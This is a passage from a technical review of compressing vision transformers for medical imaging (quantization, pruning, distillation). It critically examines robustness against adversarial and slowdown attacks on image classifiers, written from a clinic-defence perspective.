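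The INT8 and FP32 versions of Swin-Tiny had almost the same accuracy at every level of simulated noise and blur. At the strongest blur, Swin-Tiny was 98.2% accurate and MobileNetV3 was 95.9% accurate. Both figures are close to the models' accuracies on clean images, so the blur was probably too mild to reveal a weakness.

Hasan and colleagues also tested whether a confidence-like score would mark white blood cells, which the training data did not include, as unfamiliar. Quantization lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.926 to 0.922. But at a threshold that accepts 95% of the malaria images, 52% of the white blood cells also pass, and the original model was already poor at rejecting them.

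Their claim of "statistical equivalence" rests on McNemar's test, which looks only at images that one version classifies correctly and the other does not. If $b$ images are correct only in FP32 and $c$ only in INT8, the test computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

The p-value was 0.0918, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test did not find a clear difference. There may be none, or too few images may disagree to reveal one. The test also cannot detect changes that balance out. If 200 images became wrong and another 200 became right, $\chi^2$ would be zero even though 400 diagnoses had changed. To show equivalence, Hasan and colleagues would have had to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable and then show that the true difference is smaller.

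### What the attacks on the malaria models measured

Hasan and colleagues expected rounding to protect the model, an idea they call the "Quantization Shield". They ran three attacks.

| Attack | Perturbation budget | Swin-Tiny FP32 | Swin-Tiny INT8 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | not stated for this pair; tests went up to 0.1 | 15% | 68% | not given |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.03 | not given | 0% | 0% |
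| Transfer of PGD images from MobileNetV3 | 0.1 | 82% | 81% | 0% at 0.03 |

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels. The audit excluded images that the FP32 model already misclassified, so these percentages are slightly higher than robust accuracy on the full test set would be.

Hasan and colleagues conclude that the 68% was an illusion caused by gradient masking. They argue that rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which defeats FGSM's single step, while PGD overcomes this by taking many steps. But PGD also needs a gradient. If the gradient is zero, no step changes the image, so taking 20 steps instead of one makes no difference.

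Their published algorithm suggests a different explanation. It computes the gradients for both FGSM and PGD on the FP32 model, then tests both versions on the altered images. If they ran the attacks that way, rounding could not have masked the gradients, because none came from the INT8 model. The INT8 test would have been a transfer attack, using images made to fool the FP32 model. FGSM's single large step may have been too specific to the FP32 model to transfer well, while PGD may have changed the images enough to fool both.

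This explanation is also uncertain. The two versions produced very similar internal features, with a cosine similarity of 0.987 (1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction), so a gap of 53 points is surprisingly large. ViT-Tiny showed no gap, with its FP32 and INT8 versions both scoring about 61% under FGSM at a budget of 0.1. The written algorithm starts the black-box attack from images already altered to fool Swin-Tiny, but according to the text only MobileNetV3's gradients were used, so the algorithm cannot be an exact record of the experiments. Hasan and colleagues have published their code, so another team could check which model supplied the gradients and repeat the FGSM test.

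Their main conclusion, that 8-bit rounding does not protect a ViT, holds under either explanation. If the gradients came from the FP32 model, the result is even more worrying for a clinic, because an attacker who had the original model could fool the compressed version every time without seeing it.

The quantized version scored 81% on adversarial images transferred from MobileNetV3, and the FP32 version scored 82%, so the result does not show that quantization helps. The 81% score fits the findings, cited by Almalik and colleagues, that adversarial images transfer poorly between CNNs and ViTs.

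### How to attack a quantized model properly

In the worked example earlier, an output of 1.237 was rounded to 1.24. An output of 1.238 also rounds to 1.24, so the tiny change doesn't affect the rounded value and the gradient is zero. Suppose that the next layer multiplies the rounded value by 3, and that the loss rises by as much as the product does. Raising the output past 1.25 would round it to 1.26, the next level, and increase the loss by 0.06. An attack that uses the true gradient would never find this increase, because that gradient is zero.

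Athalye and colleagues solved the problem with a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. A network runs forwards to compute its answer and backwards to compute the gradient. The attack keeps the real rounding in the forward pass, so that the answer and the loss are correct. In the backward pass it replaces rounding with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Since a rounded number is close to the original, the simplest substitute is the identity function:

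$$\tilde{x} \approx x, \qquad \text{so the attack uses} \qquad \frac{\partial \tilde{x}}{\partial x} = 1.$$

This version is called the straight-through estimator. For numbers that the quantizer clips, an attacker can set the gradient to zero, because small changes to them have no effect. In the example, the estimated gradient is 3, so the attacker correctly chooses to raise the output. The estimates are slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth substitute in the forward pass as well made their attacks far less effective, and in some cases useless.

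Gradient-based attacks on quantized networks can face obstacles besides rounding. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) studied CNNs whose weights could only be −1 or 1. They attacked the networks on small photographs, changing pixel values by at most eight grey levels. A 20-step PGD attack reduced an ordinary ResNet-18 to 0% accuracy, but the binary version kept 27.0%, and 17.9% when the attack was repeated from 20 random starting points. Adversarial images computed on the ordinary network fooled the binary one more often than a direct attack did, which is a sign of gradient masking.

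They traced much of the problem to extreme output scores, which also caused the masking that Croce and Hein described. If the correct class scores 40 and the other class 0, softmax gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient depends on the difference between that probability and 1, so it vanishes. Multiplying both scores by 0.05 gives 2 and 0, which lowers the probability to 0.88. With the scores rescaled this way, PGD fooled the binary networks almost every time. An 8-bit ViT is a far less extreme case, but the check takes almost no effort.

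Lowering precision barely weakens some attacks. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that adversarial patches computed on a 32-bit CNN still succeeded more than 70% of the time against 2-bit CNNs. It also reports that patches remained effective against quantized versions of Swin-Small and DeiT-Base.

A team that wants to test an INT8 model can combine these methods:

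1. Build a copy of the model in the training software that imitates the rounding, and check on a few hundred clean images that it gives nearly the same answers as the installed version.
2. Run PGD on the copy, with real rounding in the forward pass and the smooth substitute in the backward pass. Repeat with rescaled output scores.
3. Run PGD on the FP32 original as well, because an attacker may have only that.
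4. Add an attack that needs no gradient, such as the random-square attack used in the pathology study.
5. Show all the altered images to the installed INT8 model, and count an original image as correctly classified only if the model withstands every attack on it.

If attack images made with the FP32 original fool the installed model more often than those made with the INT8 copy, the gradients in the second step are still poor, and the team should fix them before reporting a robustness score.

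## Removing weights and image patches

Quantization keeps every weight in a model but stores it with fewer bits. Other methods remove single weights, whole sections of the network, or patches of the image. Some of them shrink the model file without making the model faster, and others make the model faster without shrinking the file, so a clinic should first know whether its computer is short of space or too slow.

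### What each method saves

| Method | What it removes | Smaller file | Fewer MACs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered weight pruning | Single weights anywhere in the network | Yes, if the format skips zeros | Rarely in practice |
| Structured pruning | Whole attention heads, channels or neurons | Yes | Yes |
| Token pruning or merging | Patches of each image | No | Yes |
| Weight sharing | Separate copies of the weights for each block | Yes | No |

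Scattered pruning sets the least important weights to zero. DeiT-Small has 22 million weights, which take up 88 megabytes in FP32. If half of them are zero, a file can store the other half in 44 megabytes and mark the zeros with one bit per weight, for about 47 megabytes in total. The model probably won't run faster, because ordinary software takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Some GPUs can skip zeros, but only in a fixed pattern, such as two in every group of four weights.

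Structured pruning leaves smaller matrices, which any computer can process faster. DeiT-Small has six attention heads in each block. Removing two from every block cuts the blocks' weights by 11% and their MACs by 13%. The drawback is that removing a head with little influence overall may also remove a few useful weights.

With weight sharing, several consecutive blocks use the same weights. The file holds one copy, but the processor still runs every block, so the number of MACs stays the same.

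Token pruning drops the patches that seem to matter least for the answer, and token merging averages patches that resemble each other. Both leave the weights alone. Parekh, Shukla and Shah (2022), in *Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers*, report how much work token pruning saves in DeiT-Small. A small added network scores the tokens, and the model keeps the best 70% at each of several steps. Suppose that it does this after the third, sixth and ninth of its twelve blocks. The formula from the section on hardware then gives these values:

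| Blocks | Tokens | MACs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 197 | 1.14 billion |
| 4–6 | 138 | 0.78 billion |
| 7–9 | 97 | 0.54 billion |
| 10–12 | 68 | 0.37 billion |

These add up to about 2.8 billion. Turning the patches into tokens takes another 0.06 billion, bringing the total close to the 2.9 billion that Parekh and colleagues report. "Keeping 70%" therefore means that only about a third of the patches reach the last three blocks. Parekh and colleagues report 4.6 billion for the unpruned model and label both figures as FLOPs, but the values match MAC counts.

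| Share kept at each step | MACs | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.6 billion | 1,338 |
| 70% | 2.9 billion | 2,062 |
| 60% | 2.4 billion | 2,274 |
| 50% | 1.9 billion | 2,527 |

Throughput rises more slowly than the MACs fall. Keeping half the tokens at each step cuts the MACs by a factor of 2.4 but makes the model only 1.9 times faster. At the speed assumed earlier for a clinic's machine, keeping 70% of the tokens would cut the time for a 10,000-tile pathology slide from 15 minutes to about 10, but a clinic that reads 60 chest X-rays a day would hardly notice the difference.

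Parekh and colleagues report that this kind of token pruning lowers accuracy by no more than half a percentage point. They measured this on ordinary photographs, where the object usually fills much of the picture. On an X-ray 43 centimetres wide, each of the 14 patches in a row is about 3 centimetres wide, so a small nodule can fit inside one patch. If the scoring network drops that patch, later blocks have only the information about it that earlier blocks passed to other tokens. A clinic that uses token pruning should test the model's accuracy on small findings separately.

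### How compressed models fared in 2022

Parekh and colleagues also made an early comparison of how different kinds of compression affect attacks on ViTs. They took the Tiny, Small and Base versions of DeiT, all trained on ImageNet, and compared them with 8-bit, token-pruned, weight-shared and distilled (trained to imitate another model) versions. They computed attacks on the original models and tried them on the compressed ones, then did the reverse.

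The white-box attack was a universal perturbation, a single faint pattern that makes a model misclassify most images when added to them. PyTorch does not compute gradients through its quantized layers, which ruled out this attack on the 8-bit models, so they were tested with only three black-box attacks. One rotated and shifted the image. The other two altered the image until the model made a mistake, one by adding black and white specks and the other by blending in random noise.

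The results differed by method:

- **8-bit models** were more vulnerable than the originals to the black-box attacks, although all the ViTs resisted rotation and shifting. Attacks made on an 8-bit model worked better on the original than the reverse.
- **Token-pruned models** were more sensitive to attack than the original. Attacks computed on the original transferred well to them, but less well as the model dropped more tokens.
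- **Weight-shared models** were more robust than both the originals and the purely distilled models at all three sizes. Attacks computed on the originals still transferred very well to them.

The 8-bit result concerns noise more than deliberate attacks, since none of the three methods follows a gradient. An attacker who used the straight-through estimator described in the previous section could do much more damage. Parekh and colleagues' explanation for the transfer result is also doubtful. They suggest that 8-bit models produce stronger attacks because these models are more robust, but they had just found them to be less robust.

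The paper's conclusion states that heavy pruning makes attacks less effective, which seems to contradict the finding that pruned models are more sensitive. Both can be true if the conclusion refers to attacks transferred from the original model. An attacker who has the pruned model would not need to transfer attacks and could design them directly against it.

Weight sharing looks like the best option, but its advantage may not come from sharing alone, because the weight-shared models also used small adjustments that differ from block to block and learned from a larger model. A universal pattern is also a fairly weak test, because the same pattern has to work on every image, while PGD computes a new change for each one. Sharing saved a modest amount of space, shrinking the Base model's file from 331 to 169 megabytes, while the 8-bit version took up 89. The paper also mentions a reduction from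 86 million to 9 million parameters, but a model that small would need only about 36 megabytes in FP32, so it can't be the one in the size comparison.

For a clinic, the transfer results matter most, because the original is often a public model.

### Why a compressible model can be easier to fool

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, give a mathematical reason why structured pruning might make a model more vulnerable to attack. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which stretches changes to that input more in some directions than in others. If a few directions account for most of the stretching, engineers can discard the rest with little loss. But an attacker can then alter the input along one of the few that remain.

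A layer with four directions can be balanced, with a stretching factor of 1 in each direction, or concentrated, with a factor of 1.9 in one direction and 0.36 in the other three. The squares of the factors add up to 4 in both cases, so the weights have the same overall size. A change of length 0.1 keeps that length in the balanced layer, but in the concentrated layer it can grow to 0.19 if it points in the strongest direction. With 384 directions, the width of DeiT-Small, full concentration would make the largest factor almost 20 times as big as in a balanced layer.

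The general formula takes two steps. Let $\sigma_1$ be the largest stretching factor of a layer of width $h$. Suppose that the $k$ largest factors make up a share $1-r$ of the sum of all of them, and that the smallest of these $k$ is $(1-s)$ times the largest. The $k$ factors then add up to at least $k(1-s)\sigma_1$, so

$$\sigma_1 \leq \frac{1-r}{k(1-s)}\,\sum_i \sigma_i.$$

The sum of all the factors is at most $\sqrt{h}\,\lVert W\rVert_F$, where $\lVert W\rVert_F$ is the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). Combining the two gives the paper's bound for one layer:

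$$\sigma_1 \leq \frac{1-r}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\cdot\lVert W\rVert_F.$$

A layer that depends on fewer directions has a smaller $k$ and a higher limit on its sensitivity. With $h = 384$, $r = 0.1$ and $s = 0.5$, reducing the number of dominant directions from 100 to 40 raises the limit from $0.35\lVert W\rVert_F$ to $0.88\lVert W\rVert_F$.

To cover a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the limits for its layers. They then correct for alignment, because a change that one layer has stretched grows further only if it also points in a strong direction of the next layer. Calling the result $K$, they show for a classifier with two classes that

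$$R_{\text{attacked}} \leq R_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,K\,\lVert c\rVert.$$

The average loss under attack is at most the loss on clean images plus the product of the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the network's sensitivity and the size of the weights $c$ in its final layer. Here $\varepsilon$ limits the overall length of the change. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel instead, a second version of the bound replaces the stretching factors with the sums of the absolute weights in each row of the matrix.

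An upper bound can rise when the actual loss does not, so the bound alone does not prove that compressible models are less robust. In a test on handwritten digits, the bound was about ten times larger than the measured effect of the attack, although the two rose and fell together (correlation 0.947). A lower bound in the paper's appendix strengthens the argument. If the directions outside the top $k$ are negligible, the largest stretching factor must be at least $\lVert W\rVert_F/\sqrt{k}$. A layer with only four important directions must stretch some changes by a factor of at least $\lVert W\rVert_F/2$. Shrinking all the weights would reduce this sensitivity, and real pruning methods may also do this.

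The proofs cover simple networks without attention, so the evidence for transformers comes from experiments. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned two models pretrained on ImageNet, a ViT on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and a Swin-Tiny on SVHN (house numbers). During training, they added a penalty that pushes entire rows of weights towards zero. They attacked the models with AutoPGD, which could change each pixel value by up to two grey levels (2/255), a quarter of the standard budget of 8/255.

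| Strength of penalty | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin-Tiny, clean | Swin-Tiny, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The Swin result is more worrying for a clinic. The model's clean accuracy fell by only 1.4 points while its robust accuracy fell by 30, so a test on clean images would not have shown the loss of robustness. A weak penalty lowered each model's robust accuracy by only about two points.

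These models were ready for pruning, but the figures were measured before any rows were removed. Barsbey and colleagues did prune a CNN, ResNet-18, after adversarial training. The version trained with the penalty never matched the clean or robust accuracy of the unpruned ordinary version, which was trained without it. But when they removed many filters from both, the ordinary version deteriorated much more. Training a model to be compressible therefore makes sense only if the clinic intends to prune it heavily.

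Fine-tuning a pruned model can hide a further loss of robustness. When a robust ResNet-18 was pruned and then fine-tuned, its robust accuracy fell much faster than its clean accuracy, even when the fine-tuning included attacked images. A clinic that prunes a model and then adapts it to local X-rays should repeat the attack tests after the last round of training.

The theory does not imply that scattered pruning is harmful. In the paper's tests on a simple network, encouraging single weights to become zero partly offset the harm from concentrating weights in a few rows, but not the harm from concentrating them in a few stretching directions.

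### Pruning with attacks in mind

Adversarial pruning keeps the weights that matter for accuracy on attacked images, whereas most pruning methods choose weights for accuracy on clean ones. One such adversarial method, HYDRA, starts with an adversarially trained model and gives every weight an importance score. It adjusts the scores to reduce the loss on attacked images, keeps the highest-scoring weights, and then trains the remaining network on attacked images again.

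The choice of weights can be unstable. If one weight scores 0.501 and another 0.499, and the cut-off falls between them, a tiny adjustment swaps them. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, try to find scores that still work well after small changes. With $w$ for the weights, $s$ for the scores and $M$ for the mask that keeps the highest-scoring weights, their method solves

$$\min_{s}\ \max_{z}\ \hat{L}\big(w \odot M(s+z)\big),$$

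where $\hat{L}$ is the loss on attacked images, $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask (0 or 1), and $z$ is a small shift in the scores. At each step, the software shifts the scores in the direction that increases the loss, works out how to reduce the loss from there, and then removes the shift.

They tested this on a ViT with eight blocks and 384-dimensional tokens, and they describe the work as the first use of adversarial pruning on a transformer. They used AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

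| Weights removed | Clean, HYDRA | Clean, with S2AP | Attacked, HYDRA | Attacked, with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63.93% | 64.53% | 26.45% | 27.85% |
| 40% | 63.89% | 64.08% | 25.27% | 26.32% |
| 50% | 63.02% | 63.87% | 24.71% | 25.86% |

(The paper's text gives the highest level as 60%, but its results table gives 50%.)

S2AP adds between 1.05 and 1.40 points of robust accuracy. This gain is small, and Piras and colleagues do not report how much the ViT results vary between training runs. In their tests on CNNs, robust accuracy for a single method often varied by half a point or more. It may be more useful to know that removing 50% of the weights instead of 20% lowered robust accuracy by only about two points, with or without S2AP.

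HYDRA removed scattered weights, whereas Barsbey and colleagues warn about whole rows and directions, so this result does not refute their warning. Because the removed weights were scattered, the pruned ViT would save storage but probably no time. All of these models also misclassify more than a third of clean images, which is too many for any clinic to accept.

Barsbey and colleagues found that two other robust pruning methods, which remove whole structures from CNNs, kept layers less sensitive than ordinary pruning did. Neither method was designed to do this, and one involved no adversarial training. This suggests that limiting how much any layer can amplify a change in its input can make structured pruning safer. They also cite a benchmark in which adversarial pruning was only marginally better than removing the smallest weights. For now, they recommend combining moderate pruning with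 quantization or distillation instead of using heavy pruning alone.

### Attacks that make a model slow

The token-pruned DeiT described above keeps a fixed share of tokens, so it does the same amount of computation on every image. Input-adaptive models save time by doing less computation on simple images, but an attacker can alter an image to make them do more.

A-ViT, one such model, gives every token a halting score in each block and stops processing the token once its scores add up to nearly 1. A patch of plain background that scores 0.3 per block is dropped after four blocks. If an attacker changes the pixels so that it scores only 0.05, its total after all twelve blocks is 0.6, so the model processes it in every block. ATS samples tokens in proportion to the attention they receive and discards duplicates, so an attacker can preserve more tokens by spreading the attention evenly. AdaViT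 uses small decision networks to switch tokens, heads and blocks on or off, and an attacker can push those decisions towards "on".

Navaneet, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2023), in *SlowFormer*, attacked all three with a visible 64-by-64-pixel square, about 8% of the image. They computed one square per model, using its weights, and pasted it onto every image. Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), in *DeSparsify*, instead made faint changes to the whole image with a version of PGD. Their loss function rewards extra computation and penalises any change in the model's answer, to make the attack harder to notice.

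Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization*, compare the results for models the size of ViT-Small, which needs 4.6 billion MACs without pruning. The accuracy loss is in percentage points.

| Model | MACs, no attack | SlowFormer | Accuracy loss | DeSparsify | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
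| A-ViT | 3.70 billion | 4.60 billion | 76.5 | 4.60 billion | 0.1 |
| ATS | 3.10 billion | 4.00 billion | 78.2 | 4.20 billion | 1.2 |
| AdaViT | 2.25 billion | 3.20 billion | 76.9 | 3.27 billion | 0.2 |

These attacks can only undo the saving from pruning, so none of them makes a model use more computation than the unpruned network. On the clinic machine assumed earlier, a slide of 10,000 tiles would take about 10 minutes with ATS, 14 minutes with ATS under the DeSparsify attack, and 15 minutes with no token pruning. If the clinic bought a computer that can run the unpruned model in time, the attack is a nuisance. It matters more if the clinic chose a device or battery that is adequate only for the average pruned image.

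The effect on energy is less certain. Navaneet and colleagues did not measure power and assumed that it rises with the number of operations. Yehezkel and colleagues measured it on a GPU and report that their attack on ATS raised energy use by 72%, memory use by 37% and the number of operations by 74%. The table above implies an increase in operations of only 35%, so the 74% probably comes from a different model or setting. Goyal and colleagues report that the same attack cut throughput by about 8%, so patients would wait only slightly longer even though the device used far more electricity.

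The SlowFormer square also ruins the model's answers, which is much more serious for a clinic than the delay. Navaneet and colleagues note that an attacker could preserve the answers by adding a term to the loss. People with a financial reason to alter medical images would still gain nothing from a slow diagnosis. Someone who wanted to disrupt a clinic would also need to know which pruning method it uses, since Goyal and colleagues report that attacks on one method often transfer poorly to another.

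The simplest defence limits the number of tokens in each block, based on the average for a set of normal images. When an image exceeds the limit, the model drops the surplus tokens at random or according to a confidence rule. Goyal and colleagues report that the confidence rule reduced the MACs under the DeSparsify attack from 4.20 to 3.17 billion for ATS, from 3.27 to 2.36 billion for AdaViT and from 4.60 to 3.95 billion for A-ViT. However, the limit may also remove useful tokens from a complicated image that has not been attacked.

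Navaneet and colleagues defended against SlowFormer by training A-ViT on images with adversarial squares, computing a new square five times per pass through the data. This reduced computation under attack from 1.26 to 1.01 billion MACs, compared with 0.87 billion without an attack. Goyal and colleagues label this model ViT-Small, but the numbers fit ViT-Tiny. They conclude that nobody has yet built a comprehensive defence, and that researchers usually report operation counts without measuring energy, memory or latency.

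A clinic can avoid the problem by choosing a model that keeps a fixed number of tokens. That also makes running times easier to predict, because crowded images slow down an input-adaptive model even when nobody has tampered with them. If the clinic uses an adaptive model, it should time the model on its most complicated images.

Models that locate objects, such as software that draws boxes around suspicious areas, have another weak point in their final step, which compares candidate boxes to remove duplicates. Its running time can grow sharply with the number of boxes. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a review, describes attacks that flood this step with boxes. Pruning the network does not prevent this, but limiting the number of boxes does.

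### Rare diseases and small patient groups

Pruning methods usually rank weights by their size or their effect on the average loss. A weight that helps only with a rare disease has little effect on that average, so a method may remove it early. The same could happen to weights that matter mainly for children, patients with dark skin, or images from an old scanner. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of harm.

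Suppose a clinic tests a model on 2,000 X-rays, of which 40 show a rare disease. The original model finds 32 of the 40 and the pruned model finds 20. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 points, but the pruned model misses half of the patients with the disease instead of a fifth.

Forty cases are enough to detect a change this large if the clinic runs both models on the same images. In McNemar's test, described in the previous section, 12 lost cases and no gained ones give $\chi^2 = 12$, far above the usual threshold of 3.84. Losing only three cases gives $\chi^2 = 3$, which could be chance. For diseases with few test images, a doctor should look at every case where the models disagree.

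## Training a small model to imitate a large one

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce what a large one, the teacher, computes for the same images, whereas quantization and pruning shrink an existing model. After training, the student runs without the teacher, so the clinic never needs a computer that can hold the larger model. Pathology laboratories have the most to gain, because a large model can take hours to process their slides on an ordinary computer.

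### Learning from the teacher's scores

A label says only that an X-ray shows tuberculosis. A teacher's scores also indicate how clear the case is, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, proposed training the student on them. The software divides the scores $z$ by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

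Suppose the teacher's score for "tuberculosis" exceeds its score for "normal" by 6 on one X-ray and by 3 on another. At the usual temperature of 1, the probabilities of tuberculosis are 99.8% and 95.3%, which are close. At a temperature of 4 they are 81.8% and 67.9%, so the student can learn that the second X-ray is a less typical case.

The student's loss combines the teacher's softened probabilities $p^T$ with the correct label $y$:

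$$L = \alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^T(\tau)\,\|\,p^S(\tau)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, p^S(1)\big).$$

KL measures how far the student's probabilities $p^S$ are from the teacher's, and CE is the ordinary training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives the correct class. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two. On the second X-ray, a student whose tuberculosis score is only 1 higher than its score for the other class gives tuberculosis a softened probability of 56.2%, against the teacher's 67.9%. The KL term is 0.029, or 0.459 after multiplying by $\tau^2 = 16$, and the CE term is 0.313. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the loss is 0.386. Without the factor $\tau^2$, a high temperature would make the KL term too small to matter.

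The small model learns to match the probability that the large model assigns to each diagnosis. If there are only two possible diagnoses, this amounts to one number per image, because the two probabilities add up to one. With seven skin conditions, the probabilities also show which other diagnoses an image resembles, for example that a harmless mole looks somewhat like a melanoma.

### Learning from the teacher's internal features

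The large pathology models are encoders, which turn each tile of a slide into a list of numbers called features. A laboratory then trains a small classifier on the features of its own labelled slides. Because the large encoder produces no diagnostic scores, the student encoder has to imitate its tokens, the vectors from which the features are taken.

Kaspar, Ignatov and Boeva (2026), in *DistillPath*, compare the tokens in three ways. The student's class token $s$ has 384 numbers and the teacher's class token $t$ has up to 1,536, so a small extra network $g$ converts one length to the other. The first loss is

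$$L_{\cos} = 1 - \cos\big(g(s), t\big),$$

which is zero when the two lists point in the same direction. A second loss does the same for every patch token. The third compares relations within a batch of tiles. It divides each distance between two class tokens by the average distance in the batch, then penalises differences between teacher and student. If three tiles are 10, 20 and 30 apart in the teacher and 1, 2 and 3 apart in the student, both sets become 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and there is no penalty. The loss treats the angles between tiles in a similar way. After training, the developers discard the teacher and the extra network.

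Filiot, Dop and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling foundation models for robust and efficient models in digital pathology*, trained their student, H0-mini, differently. They make two altered copies of each tile and pass the tokens through "heads", extra output layers from the teacher's original training, to get the scores $h$. The class-token loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[H\big(h_1^{T}, h_2^{S}\big) + H\big(h_2^{T}, h_1^{S}\big)\Big],$$

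where $H$ is cross-entropy, the subscripts number the copies, and $T$ and $S$ mark teacher and student. The student has to match what the teacher computed for the other copy, which rewards it for ignoring the alterations. In DistillPath, teacher and student receive the same altered tile. DistillPath also works with any teacher whose tokens are accessible, whereas many developers do not release the heads that H0-mini's method needs.

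### Who pays for the training

Filiot and colleagues trained H0-mini to imitate H-Optimus-0, a ViT with 1.1 billion parameters. H0-mini has 86 million, about 13 times fewer (the paper's summary has "several orders of magnitude"). The training data were 43 million tiles from 6,093 slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection. Training took 4,350 GPU-hours on 128 GPUs, 1.7 times as long as training a model of the same size without a larger model to imitate.

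The DistillPath students have 22 million parameters and learned from 6,000 TCGA slides. Training each one took 24 to 29 hours on one high-end consumer graphics card. The training was this short partly because the students started from an encoder that the company kaiko had already trained on pathology images. These figures don't include training the teachers.

A clinic that downloads a finished student model pays for none of this, but it still needs labelled slides to train its classifier and more to test it. It also cannot control what the student learned. Both projects drew all their training slides from TCGA, so a laboratory with unusual tissue or staining methods cannot assume that the student was trained on anything similar.

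### How much accuracy the students keep

Kaspar and colleagues tested the teacher and student models the same way. EVA is the average score on seven tasks, such as recognising tumours and outlining cell nuclei. HEST is the correlation between gene activity predicted from the image and that measured in the tissue.

| Model | Parameters | EVA | HEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 632 million | 0.810 | 0.398 |
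| UNI2-h | 681 million | 0.806 | 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 1.1 billion | 0.803 | 0.415 |
| H0-mini | 86 million | 0.784 | 0.396 |
| kaiko, before distillation | 22 million | 0.764 | 0.349 |
| DistillPath, taught by Virchow2 | 22 million | 0.795 | 0.371 |
| DistillPath, taught by UNI2-h | 22 million | 0.772 | 0.375 |
| DistillPath, taught by H-Optimus-0 | 22 million | 0.769 | 0.376 |
| DistillPath, taught by H0-mini | 22 million | 0.771 | 0.387 |

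The student trained to imitate Virchow2 scores within 0.015 of its teacher on EVA with 29 times fewer parameters. It also scores higher than H0-mini, but most of that lead comes from one breast-tumour task, and H0-mini is better on five of the seven tasks. On HEST, this student scores lowest of the four. The largest teacher, H-Optimus-0, produced the student with the lowest EVA score. Kaspar and colleagues trained each student only once, so the small differences between the last three may be due to chance.

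On a MacBook Pro's built-in GPU, encoding a 10,000-tile slide would take about 25 seconds with DistillPath, two minutes with H0-mini and 23 minutes with H-Optimus-0.

Comparing H0-mini with Phikon is a fairer test of distillation, because Phikon is the same size and learned from the same slides without a teacher. In tests by Filiot and colleagues, H0-mini scored 0.782 on EVA and 0.404 on HEST, while Phikon scored 0.767 and 0.378. The two training methods differ in other details, but for a laboratory that can run a model of this size, H0-mini is the better model at the same running cost.

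### When a medical teacher makes the student worse

The choice of teacher also matters outside pathology. In *Knowledge Distillation from Medical Vision Foundation Models to Lightweight Networks*, Liu (2026) compared two teachers for models meant to run on small devices. RETFound is a ViT-Large pretrained on about 904,000 retinal images. ConvNeXt-Base is a CNN with less than a third as many parameters, pretrained only on ordinary photographs. Liu fine-tuned both on each task, then trained two small CNNs, MobileNetV3-Small and EfficientNet-Lite0, to imitate their output scores.

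The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, over three training runs. The skin task has seven diagnoses, and the retinal task has five grades of diabetic eye disease.

| Task and student | No teacher | Taught by ConvNeXt | Taught by RETFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, MobileNetV3 | 77.8% | 82.6% | 76.3% |
| Skin, EfficientNet | 82.1% | 84.3% | 81.1% |
| Retina, MobileNetV3 | 59.9% | 63.5% | 62.2% |
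| Retina, EfficientNet | 59.9% | 66.5% | 61.7% |

ConvNeXt was the better teacher every time, even on the retinal images that RETFound's developers had trained it for. Liu concludes that a teacher's accuracy after fine-tuning matters more than medical pretraining. The teachers' own scores support this. On the skin task, RETFound reached 80.2%, less than EfficientNet achieved without a teacher, so EfficientNet had little to learn from it. But the two teachers also differ in architecture, and a CNN may be easier than a ViT for a small CNN to imitate. Liu also tried 30 combinations of temperature and weight for ConvNeXt on the skin task and only nine for RETFound. A clinic or its supplier can still guard against an unhelpful teacher with one extra training run, by training the student without a teacher and keeping the better version.

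Dynamic INT8 quantization changed the students' accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, which is one image in the retinal test set of about 366. MobileNetV3's file shrank from 5.9 to 4.2 megabytes, but the file for EfficientNet, which consists mostly of convolutions, hardly changed in size. Liu reports about 650 milliseconds per image for the INT8 MobileNetV3 on one thread of a laptop CPU. In their malaria audit, Hasan and colleagues timed a MobileNetV3 with a file of almost the same size at 11 milliseconds on four cores. The difference in cores cannot explain such a large gap, so a clinic should time the model itself before planning around the slower figure. Liu did not test altered images or attacks.

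### Consistency across scanners and stains

An encoder should produce nearly the same features for the same tissue whichever scanner or stain the laboratory uses. PLISM, a public dataset for checking this, contains 46 types of human tissue, stained in 13 ways and digitised on seven scanners, which makes 91 slide images. Filiot and colleagues cut each image into 16,278 tiles at matching positions.

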